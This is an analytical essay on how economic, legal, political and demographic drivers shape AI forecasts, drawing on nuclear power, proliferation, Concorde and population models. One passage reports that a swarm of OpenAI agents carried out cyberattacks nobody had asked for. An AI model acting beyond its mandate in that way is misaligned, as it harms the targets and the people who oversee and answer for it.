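### How much was regulation?

Slower growth in electricity demand explains a large part of why the nuclear forecasts were too high. Forecasters expected demand to grow 7 to 8% a year. Over 25 years, demand multiplies by 5.4 at 7% growth and by 2.1 at 3%. Existing plants cover the starting level, so the additional supply that utilities need is 4.4 times that level at 7% growth but only 1.1 times at 3%, a quarter as much. The forecasts could therefore have been four times too high even if utilities had built nuclear plants for the expected share of new supply. Planners in France, where the government launched a large reactor programme, also overestimated demand. They forecast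 750 terawatt-hours for 2000, and Global Chance, a French energy policy group, puts the actual figure at around 430.

High interest rates made delays in building reactors more expensive. Suppose a utility spreads a reactor's cost evenly over the construction period and pays interest until the reactor opens. Over five years at 5%, interest adds about 11% to the cost. Ten years at 5% or five years at 12% adds roughly 26%, and ten years at 12% adds 75%. A new safety rule that delayed a plant in 1980 was much more expensive than the same rule would have been in 1965, when interest rates were lower, and accountants can assign the extra cost to either the rule or the interest rate.

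Nuclear plants also became more expensive to build. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied five decades of American data and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first one. Indirect costs, such as supervising workers on site, made up over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives regulation a larger role, because changing standards forced some builders to redo work halfway through. But it also concludes that the effect of rules is hard to separate from the effects of management and design, and that some rules were responses to accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

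Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs rose much less outside the United States and fell in some countries, including South Korea. So reactors did not have to become more expensive. Stable rules could explain the difference, but so could standard designs and experienced builders. The comparison also excludes interest during construction, so it leaves out much of the cost of delays.

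The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was only partly to blame for the decline in American nuclear construction, because reactor orders had already collapsed. American utilities placed their last order in 1978, and by 1994 they had completed none of the reactors ordered after 1973. The stricter rules that followed the accident raised the cost of plants already under way. Public opposition had a similar effect. Gielecki and Hewlett note that some polls found support for nuclear power in general, but that few people would accept a new plant nearby. In 1989 Californian voters closed the Rancho Seco plant, partly because it performed poorly.

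### What carries over to AI

When growth in AI sales slows, the need for additional data centres falls by much more than sales do, as it did for power plants. The main difference is that chips wear out and become outdated quickly. *GATE* assumes that the stock of compute loses about 30% of its value a year, so companies would keep replacing old chips with better ones even if demand were flat, whereas a utility with enough reactors could stop ordering for decades.

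American nuclear reactors became more expensive as the industry gained experience, while a dollar buys about 50% more computing each year. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so an AI company can correct a bad demand forecast sooner than a utility that had to commit to a reactor many years ahead. AI companies also keep changing what they sell, whereas reactors produced the same electricity as coal plants and had to compete on price.

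Goodman and Krymm listed the right constraints in their forecast but gave them too little weight. An AI forecaster who adds a year or two for "geopolitics and macroeconomics" may be making the same mistake.

However, an error of that size would do less damage to a forecast of what AI can do. Nuclear capacity was what the forecasters were predicting, so a tenfold miss ruined the forecast. Training compute is an input to AI capability, and it normally grows tenfold in about 17 months. A company with a tenth of the expected compute would be 17 months behind if growth then returned to trend, and 27 months behind if spending kept growing at the halved rate.

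## Legal and political drivers

A recession can slow AI only by making compute harder to pay for. Governments can do that too, but they can also withdraw an existing model, as the American government did in June 2026. The effect of a law or political decision on a forecast depends on whether it applies to training (building a model), release (giving people outside the company access to it) or use. Use includes what the company's own researchers do with the model, which affects how fast AI improves.

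### Six channels

| Channel | Training | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Main effect | Little effect | Some effect, since the same chips serve customers |
| Licensing or blocking of models | If the law covers training | Main effect | If the government blocks a released model |
| Duties before release | Only if they begin with training | Delay | Delay |
| Liability | Little effect | Main effect | Some effect |
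| State funding | Speeds it up | Little effect | Speeds it up through government purchases |
| Agreements between states | Main effect | Possible | Possible |

Export controls on chips mainly slow training abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the United States' advantage over China at about nine to one in AI compute. New controls work slowly, because a country keeps the chips it already has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is asking Congress for three more laws on chips, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

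Licensing can affect all three stages. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or commercial release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Testing requirements usually delay customers' access by the length of the test without changing the model's abilities. Amodei would apply them earlier, requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally.

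Liability leads a company to expect to pay damages if its model harms someone, so it mostly affects what companies release and to whom. Because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, liability gives it too little reason to avoid the largest disasters. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient on its own, and Amodei argues that complying with a new AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

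State funding can pay for training or bring companies more customers. In June 2026 President Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agreements between states usually aim to limit training, since a limit in one country achieves less if another country continues training.

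### What governments and companies did in 2026

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The framework covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify. The order sets no limit on training and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It therefore had no direct effect on capability, but customers of participating companies might wait a month longer for new models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers could decline to take part.

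Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days.

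The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The department also treated access to the model as an export, although users receive only its answers and never its weights, the numbers that make it work. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

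A forecaster who had studied only the written law would have seen little chance of a worldwide withdrawal. Four days before the letter, Heath (2026) came closer to anticipating it by arguing in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

For 19 days the public could not use either model, but capability hardly changed, because Anthropic still had the weights. The most likely loss was in research, since the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast, the figure for October given earlier, and Anthropic lost all of that help for 19 days, it would have fallen 19 × (1 − 1/1.7) ≈ 8 days behind. This is an upper limit, and the real loss was probably much smaller,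 because Anthropic still had its older models.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On June 26, at the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of trusted partners, and the government approved a general launch on July 8. The public waited at least 12 days for a model that OpenAI had already trained. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers.

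Politics may also have influenced the choice of target, since the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. A simpler explanation is Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The government then restricted OpenAI's next model as well.

The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders therefore did not know which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent evidence that the system amounts to licensing. Forecasters cannot model an unpublished rule directly, but they can record how long the government has held models back, which so far is 12 days in one case and 19 in the other.

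In September the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in capabilities because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, so the essay had no immediate effect on capability or availability.

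On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Customers may get the model up to six weeks later. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

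### Waiting periods inside a technical model

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. This kind of rule is easy to add to models like the AI Futures Model, which already links AI's help with research to the pace of progress. Lifland (2026) did so for two milestones in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's latest model for a third, superintelligence.

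| Wait before use in research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Because both analyses use the same group's modelling, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

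The delays are small because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the best model already in service. The company loses only the small advantage of the newest AI over one that is two months older.

A simplified calculation shows how these losses add up. Suppose better AI makes research speed grow at a rate g per month, and the rule makes researchers use AI that is L months old. They then work at e^(−gL) of full speed, which for a short wait is slower by a fraction of about gL. Over T months they fall behind by about

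delay ≈ g·L·T = L × ln(s₁/s₀),

where s₀ and s₁ are the speeds of research at the start and the end. If research speeds up 2.7-fold on the way to a milestone, the delay is about one waiting period. If it speeds up 7.4-fold, the delay is about two. The actual models also track chips and staff, but these two values come close to the results in the table, where the superhuman AI researcher arrives about one waiting period late and the automation of white-collar work about two.

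The formula also makes the effect of a law depend on a technical assumption. If AI does not speed up research, s₁ equals s₀ and the delay is zero. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept such a rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

Lifland's estimates generously assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If it covered only major new models, companies could keep their researchers close to the frontier with frequent small updates, and the delay would shrink. The estimates are also medians of wide distributions, and they don't account for how likely governments are to adopt the rule.

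Critics consider Anthropic's 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude models follow once AI starts to improve itself. Even stopping all research for 14 days each time would add only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of this, because research doesn't stop.

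The six-week training delay has an even smaller modelled effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the training run starts later but with better algorithms. The estimate may still leave out part of the slowdown, because a discovery helps fully only after the company has trained a model with it.

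Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His judgement and Lifland's can both be right, because Lifland estimates when dangerous AI will exist and Amodei is describing Anthropic's position in the race.

### Limits on research compute

A cap on the compute that companies may use to improve capabilities has a much larger modelled effect than a waiting period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap would cut that compute to about a quarter. A waiting period affects only how good the AI researchers are, while a cap also reduces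 the experiments and training runs on which progress depends.

A policy that reduces a company's research share could also make its models more available to customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting the research share to 19% raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The Commerce Department's June order did the opposite, taking the models away from customers while leaving research almost untouched. A forecaster who puts both in one "regulation" category would combine opposite effects.

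*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap slows progress at once, while a waiting period has more of its benefits in the long term. Lifland and Dean, who posted it under those forum names, slightly prefer the cap and would ideally combine the two. In a forecast, a cap would therefore delay early milestones such as the automated coder more, while a waiting period would mainly delay later ones.

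A law can also change the outcome of AI development without changing when capabilities arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If a rule shifts compute from customers to safety research, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the model's baseline, this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Among the rules Gan tested, cutting capability research as well reduces the probability by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumed values, including how well safety research works. A forecaster who measured this policy's importance by how far it moved the arrival dates would give it zero weight.

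### One country or two

American rules can delay advanced AI by at most a year or so unless China slows down too, because China would catch up. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to close the gap if American companies stopped, because much of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. An agreement between the two countries could delay advanced AI by years and potentially decades. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* comes from such an agreement.

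Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage, because that advantage is having more compute, not being months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could recover lost time quickly. The argument fails if export controls collapse, or if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. A slowdown would also do little to delay dangerous AI if the United States resumes at full speed as soon as China comes close.

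International agreements need at least two governments to agree, take longer to negotiate, and require each side to verify the other's compliance. If an agreement collapsed, companies could also make up much of the delay quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, as noted earlier. If that continued through a five-year agreement, the world would be producing almost 100 times as much compute per year at the end as at the start, and companies could put that compute into research once the agreement collapsed. A forecaster should therefore consider how a five-year agreement might end before counting it as a five-year delay.

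An unlikely international agreement affects the mean date much more than a likely waiting period does. Suppose waiting periods have an 80% chance of causing a two-month delay, and an agreement has a 10% chance of causing a ten-year delay. The waiting periods add 1.6 months to the mean date and the agreement adds 12. The median moves by about two months with or without the agreement, because the agreement has only a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who publishes only the median would leave out almost all of the effect of international politics.

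### Who could build nuclear weapons and who wanted them

Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons to more states show how much such political decisions can matter. In a 1960 presidential debate, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. In March 1963, as president, he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Counts of the states that actually acquired nuclear weapons include Israel, which has never confirmed having them but probably built its first in the late 1960s.

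| Kennedy's warning | Nuclear powers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 1960, for the end of 1964 | 10–20 | 5 |
| Made in 1963, for 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Made in 1963, for 1975 | 15–20 | 6, or 7 with India, which tested a device in 1974 |

Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a Brookings Institution study, reviews decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons. Early forecasters tended to count the states that could build a bomb and gave less attention to which states wanted one. On a strict reading, Kennedy's phrase of 1960 described only the ability to build a bomb, and it was much closer to the truth as a forecast of that ability. Sweden, Canada, West Germany and Japan all had the necessary industry and scientists. Sweden did preparatory work on a weapon but gave it up in the 1960s.

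Suppose 20 states could have built a nuclear weapon by 1975 and seven had done so. A forecaster who counted only ability, and not motive, would implicitly have predicted 20, overestimating the number by a factor of about three. That error is smaller than those in the forecasts of nuclear power, but it came from leaving out a political driver almost completely.

Another possible explanation is that Kennedy was right about the danger and his warning helped to prevent it. His forecast was conditional, since he said that his numbers for the 1970s would come true "unless we are successful" in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests later in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The United States also protected its allies and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons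 work in the 1970s.

Forecasters may also have underestimated the technical difficulty. Iraq and Libya both tried for years and failed. But difficulty cannot explain why the rich industrial states that made up much of the early lists stayed without weapons. Motives, alliances and treaties explain this better, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The proliferation forecasts were about who would acquire an existing technology, so they are little help in predicting when a new AI ability will become feasible. They are more useful for predicting how many countries will build dangerous AI once a few can. But governments may show less restraint with AI than they did with nuclear weapons, because giving up advanced AI, unlike giving up the bomb, might lose them a great deal of commercial income.

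### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected airlines to buy about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. They bought none, and only 14 Concordes, the British-French model, entered airline service. Engineers had solved the main technical problem by 1969, when Concorde first flew. In 1973 the same agency banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land because of the noise, which ruled out supersonic coast-to-coast flights.

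High costs are the rival explanation. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect. Oil prices quadrupled within the following year, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The ban could still have contributed, however, because the agency had proposed it in 1970 and airlines could anticipate it.

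Ocean routes are a better test because the ban hardly affected them. Even there, only the British and French national airlines bought Concordes, which suggests that cost would have kept the market small without any ban. But the ban also made the cost problem worse, because with fewer routes open, manufacturers could expect to sell fewer aircraft and had to recover more of the development cost from each one.

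## Demographic drivers

Population changes slowly, whereas laws and recessions can arrive within months. Demographers can predict much of the change because everyone who will be 30 or older in 2050 is already alive. Population could affect AI through the number of researchers, the migration of specialists, the age of the workforce and the number of customers, but published scenarios almost never treat any of these as a driver.

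### Researchers, migrants and customers

Each further improvement in a technology tends to take more research than the last. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while income per person in the richest countries has grown at a merely constant rate. The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula that fits this pattern, which Kremer (1993) discusses in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In the long run, technology improves at the rate

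n ÷ (1 − φ),

where n is the growth rate of the population, and so of the number of researchers, and φ (below 1) measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If n halves, progress eventually halves too. The UN's 2024 projection puts the world's population at 8.23 billion in 2025 and 9.66 billion in 2050. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, fitted a curve to this projection, and its yearly growth falls from about 0.9% to 0.5%.

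Birth rates take decades to affect the supply of AI researchers. A child born today will not finish a doctorate until the 2050s, but an AI company can hire physicists and programmers from other fields next month. Over five years, salaries and recruitment therefore matter far more.

Migration can have an effect within a few years, or immediately when a government targets people already in their jobs, as the American order of June 2026 did when it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. At a hypothetical company, research staff grows 20% a year and a third of that growth comes from abroad. If a visa rule stops those arrivals, growth drops to about 13%, and after four years the company has a fifth fewer researchers than it planned.

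The world loses less than the company does, because the specialists can work elsewhere. Migration therefore has more effect on which country leads than on when a capability first arrives. It could still delay that arrival somewhat if the specialists end up in countries with fewer chips for experiments.

The number of customers matters least. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) cites studies in which drug companies developed more drugs for markets that population change had enlarged. But the UN expects the world's population to grow only 17% by 2050, while Anthropic's revenue has recently grown by more than that in a single quarter. For decades, AI companies' sales will depend mainly on how much each customer spends.

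### Ageing and automation

The evidence is strongest for ageing. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the adoption of industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. Because robots last about 12 years and buyers have to plan ahead, they used the change in this ratio that the UN expected between 1990 and 2025.

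Firms added 0.15 more robots per thousand industrial workers each year in countries where the ratio rose by an extra 20 percentage points, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States. Over the whole period, this adds up to about three more robots per thousand workers, or half of the gap between the two countries. The average country went from 0.63 robots per thousand workers to 3.47. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries.

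The causation could also run the other way, since countries that automate may attract fewer young immigrants and so age faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which could hardly have been affected by later robot adoption. The estimated effect was slightly larger, at 0.16 robots a year. Comparing earlier and later periods within the same country gave similar but less precise results.

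Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that middle-aged and younger workers do most of the manual work in factories, so when these workers become scarce, their wages rise and machines become a better investment. Changes in migration can create the same scarcity more quickly. They cite a study of American farms, which adopted mechanical harvesters after the government excluded temporary Mexican workers.

This explanation does not carry over easily to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on the adoption of computers, and in their theory older workers specialise in services and support. If AI mostly does office work, ageing makes the workers it competes with relatively more plentiful, which could weaken the case for replacing them. AI that controls factory robots would fit the historical pattern better.

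Ageing also affects automation slowly. Over five years, the difference in ageing between Germany and the United States adds less than one robot per thousand workers. Over decades, the effect can reach countries that are not ageing quickly, because ageing countries also develop and export more automation technology.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, made a long-range forecast with population as its only variable. In *Doomsday*, they calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They did not mean this literally, and the exact day, Heinz von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The date passed last month, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

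Their argument began with how people differ from other animals. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they increase. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may develop better technology and grow faster. If N is the population and each person adds to it at a rate a, then

dN/dt = a·N.

Von Foerster and colleagues let a rise with N. In the simplest case a = a₀·N, which gives

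dN/dt = a₀·N².

Dividing both sides by N² turns this into a statement about 1/N, which falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, t₀. Therefore

1/N = a₀·(t₀ − t), or N = K ÷ (t₀ − t), with K = 1/a₀.

As 1/N approaches zero, N grows without bound. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so if doomsday is 60 years away, the next doubling takes 30 years and the one after it 15.

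To find the constants, von Foerster and colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They let the power of the time remaining vary and got 0.99, almost exactly the simple case:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The typical error over two thousand years was about 7%, and the estimated uncertainty in the date was 5.5 years either way. The table compares the formula's results with actual population in billions. The population figures for 1960 and 1990 come from Kremer, and the 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The 2000 and 2020 figures are rounded UN estimates.

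| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 0.92 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | 5.8 |

For more than 30 years the formula seemed accurate, or even slightly low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's projection in 1994. The growth rate showed the departure from the formula two decades before total population did. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968, when the formula implied 1.7%, but averaged 1.8% in the 1980s, when the formula implied about 2.4%.

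Falling fertility caused the break. Von Foerster and colleagues had combined births and deaths into the single rate a, which could only rise as population grew, so their equation could not represent people becoming richer and choosing smaller families. Little in two thousand years of data suggested this would happen, because for most of that time few societies were rich enough.

The forecast applied only if population kept growing as before. Von Foerster and colleagues knew that lower fertility could change the outcome. They calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families as possible means. They were more confident about technology, which they expected to keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than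 starve.

Later curve-fitters mostly changed the date of the predicted singularity. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put it at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko instead predicted that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, although the UN's projection already reached that number in 2025 and keeps rising until well after 2050. Like the earlier curves, Yakovenko's has no variable for fertility.

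### Machines in place of people

Kremer gave the squared term an economic explanation. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, and each person has about the same chance of making one. Technology (A) therefore grows at a rate proportional to population (p):

growth rate of A = g·p.

In a poor society, better technology feeds more people and leaves income per person unchanged. If output is A·p^α, with α below 1 because land is limited, population then grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. Combining the two gives

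growth rate of p = g·p ÷ (1 − α),

which is the doomsday equation again. Kremer found that it matched population growth over most of the last million years. Kremer also allowed birth rates to fall once people become rich enough, which ends the acceleration.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a similar equation to the value of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted equation, output becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman takes this as a sign that the economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible way for growth to speed up again. The equation also overestimates growth since 1990, so it has the same kind of problem as the population curve.

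Davidson attributes the end of accelerating economic growth to a change in population growth. Until about 1880, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. This loop broke when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore it, because companies can spend output on building more AI. *GATE* has a related loop, in which output pays for more compute.

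Davidson gave more than a 10% chance to "explosive growth" by 2100, meaning that the world economy grows by over 30% a year. This estimate combines at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with at least a one-third chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. Without it, Davidson expected growth to slow as the population levels off.

The acceleration may instead have ended because ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century, in which case adding machine researchers would help less. Davidson considered this but thought fertility was the more likely cause, because in several growth models output would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output.

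A broader objection is that fertility was an unforeseen driver, so another may appear. Davidson lists possible bottlenecks: regulation, scarce materials, slow physical experiments, the time people need to adapt, and others nobody has thought of. However, machines do not need 20 years to grow up, and their number does not depend on how many children people want. Davidson adds that companies and governments would have huge incentives to remove any bottleneck, and that only one country would need to succeed.

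Even if the fertility decline is not repeated, the growth of a machine population also depends on its rate of reproduction. Zaccone and colleagues model humanoid robots as a population. Robots that build robots multiply on their own only if each produces more than one replacement before it wears out, much as a human population shrinks when families have too few children. That number depends on the factories, chips and electricity that owners are willing to pay for, and on what governments allow. Zaccone and colleagues leave regulation out of their equations, and they say that the date when robots outnumber people varies greatly with the assumptions.

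Households chose to spend less on children, and owners or voters could conceivably choose to spend less on machines. That is less likely to happen everywhere at once, because a country or company that holds back can lose out to a rival, while a couple who have only one child face no such competition. This makes the case for AI restarting the loop stronger than the case for the doomsday curve was. But it depends on continued rivalry, which an agreement like the one in *AI 2040* would suspend.

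### What the omission costs by 2030 and by 2060

Leaving demography out does almost no harm to a forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2030. If births around the world halved tomorrow, the number of AI researchers in 2030 would be the same. Migration could change which company or country is ahead, so a scenario about rivalry between the United States and China should include it. Ageing may affect how many robots factories install, but the effect over five years is too small to change most forecasts.

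How much slower population growth affects AI by 2060 depends on whether AI takes over most research. If it does so in the next decade or two, the number of human researchers will matter little to what AI can do. If AI's help with research stalls and people still do most of the work, population growth will matter more. If progress then slows in step with the UN's projection of population growth, to 56% of today's rate by 2050, the world will have made about 19 years' worth of progress at today's pace by that year instead of 25. A milestone that a steady trend puts in 2050 would arrive after 2060. The delay would be shorter if a growing share of people went into research.

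The social effects of AI depend partly on population trends. If a country's workforce shrinks by a quarter over 30 years, AI could take over a quarter of its work without putting anyone out of a job. In a country with a growing workforce, the same AI could cause mass unemployment. A scenario for 2060 that projects the same job losses for both countries would be wrong about at least one of them, even if its forecast of AI's abilities were right.

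## From what AI can do to what it is used for

A forecast of job losses has to cover adoption as well as feasibility, but surveys of AI researchers mostly cover feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey at the time, which collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues.

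### How the survey defined its milestones

The main milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues is "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to think "feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A single task, such as folding laundry, counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. A forecast would therefore not be proved wrong just because people had no laundry robots at home.

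These instructions exclude most laws, customers' habits and wars from the forecast. They still include cost, because the machine has to be cheaper than a worker. A robot that costs $20 an hour is cheaper than a worker paid $60 an hour but not one paid $5, so the forecast date depends partly on wages.

Grace and colleagues also asked what had caused past progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least, but they considered all five important.

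Funding is the only clearly economic input on that list, and none is legal or political, so the answers could not have shown whether respondents thought politics was decisive. More people than expected answered that halving an input would have prevented none of the progress or all of it, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. They also warn that AI researchers may lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI".

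### The 69-year gap

The survey's second question about full automation was when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were again told to think of feasibility. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% for each question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, which had 352 respondents.

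| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. It may be a framing effect, in which different descriptions of the same event lead to different answers. Respondents also answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers just before the one about all occupations. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

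Another possibility is that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Their other answers count against this. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

Respondents were told to assume undisrupted science only for the question about tasks, so they may have allowed for a disruption when they answered the one about occupations. That disruption would have to be quite likely to explain the whole gap. Suppose respondents saw an 85% chance of full automation by 2116 if science continued undisrupted. For their overall estimate to fall to 50%, they would need to see a 41% chance of a disruption that delayed automation past that date.

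Grace and colleagues tested the questions on volunteers and thought some respondents might also have read the question about occupations as one about adoption, despite the instruction. If so, the 2116 estimate includes guesses about law, habit and cost that nobody can separate from the technical forecast. A shorter journal version from October 2025, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, mentions neither this explanation nor the one about physical work.

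*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, merges the answers to the survey's two questions and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fair summary if both questions describe the same event, but if one of them partly measures adoption, the range mixes two different forecasts.

The format of the question mattered too. People asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by set years in effect put the 50% point 34 years away.

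About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted took part, and the sample could bias the dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who had studied in Asia answered less often than average and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a more representative sample would have given an earlier date.

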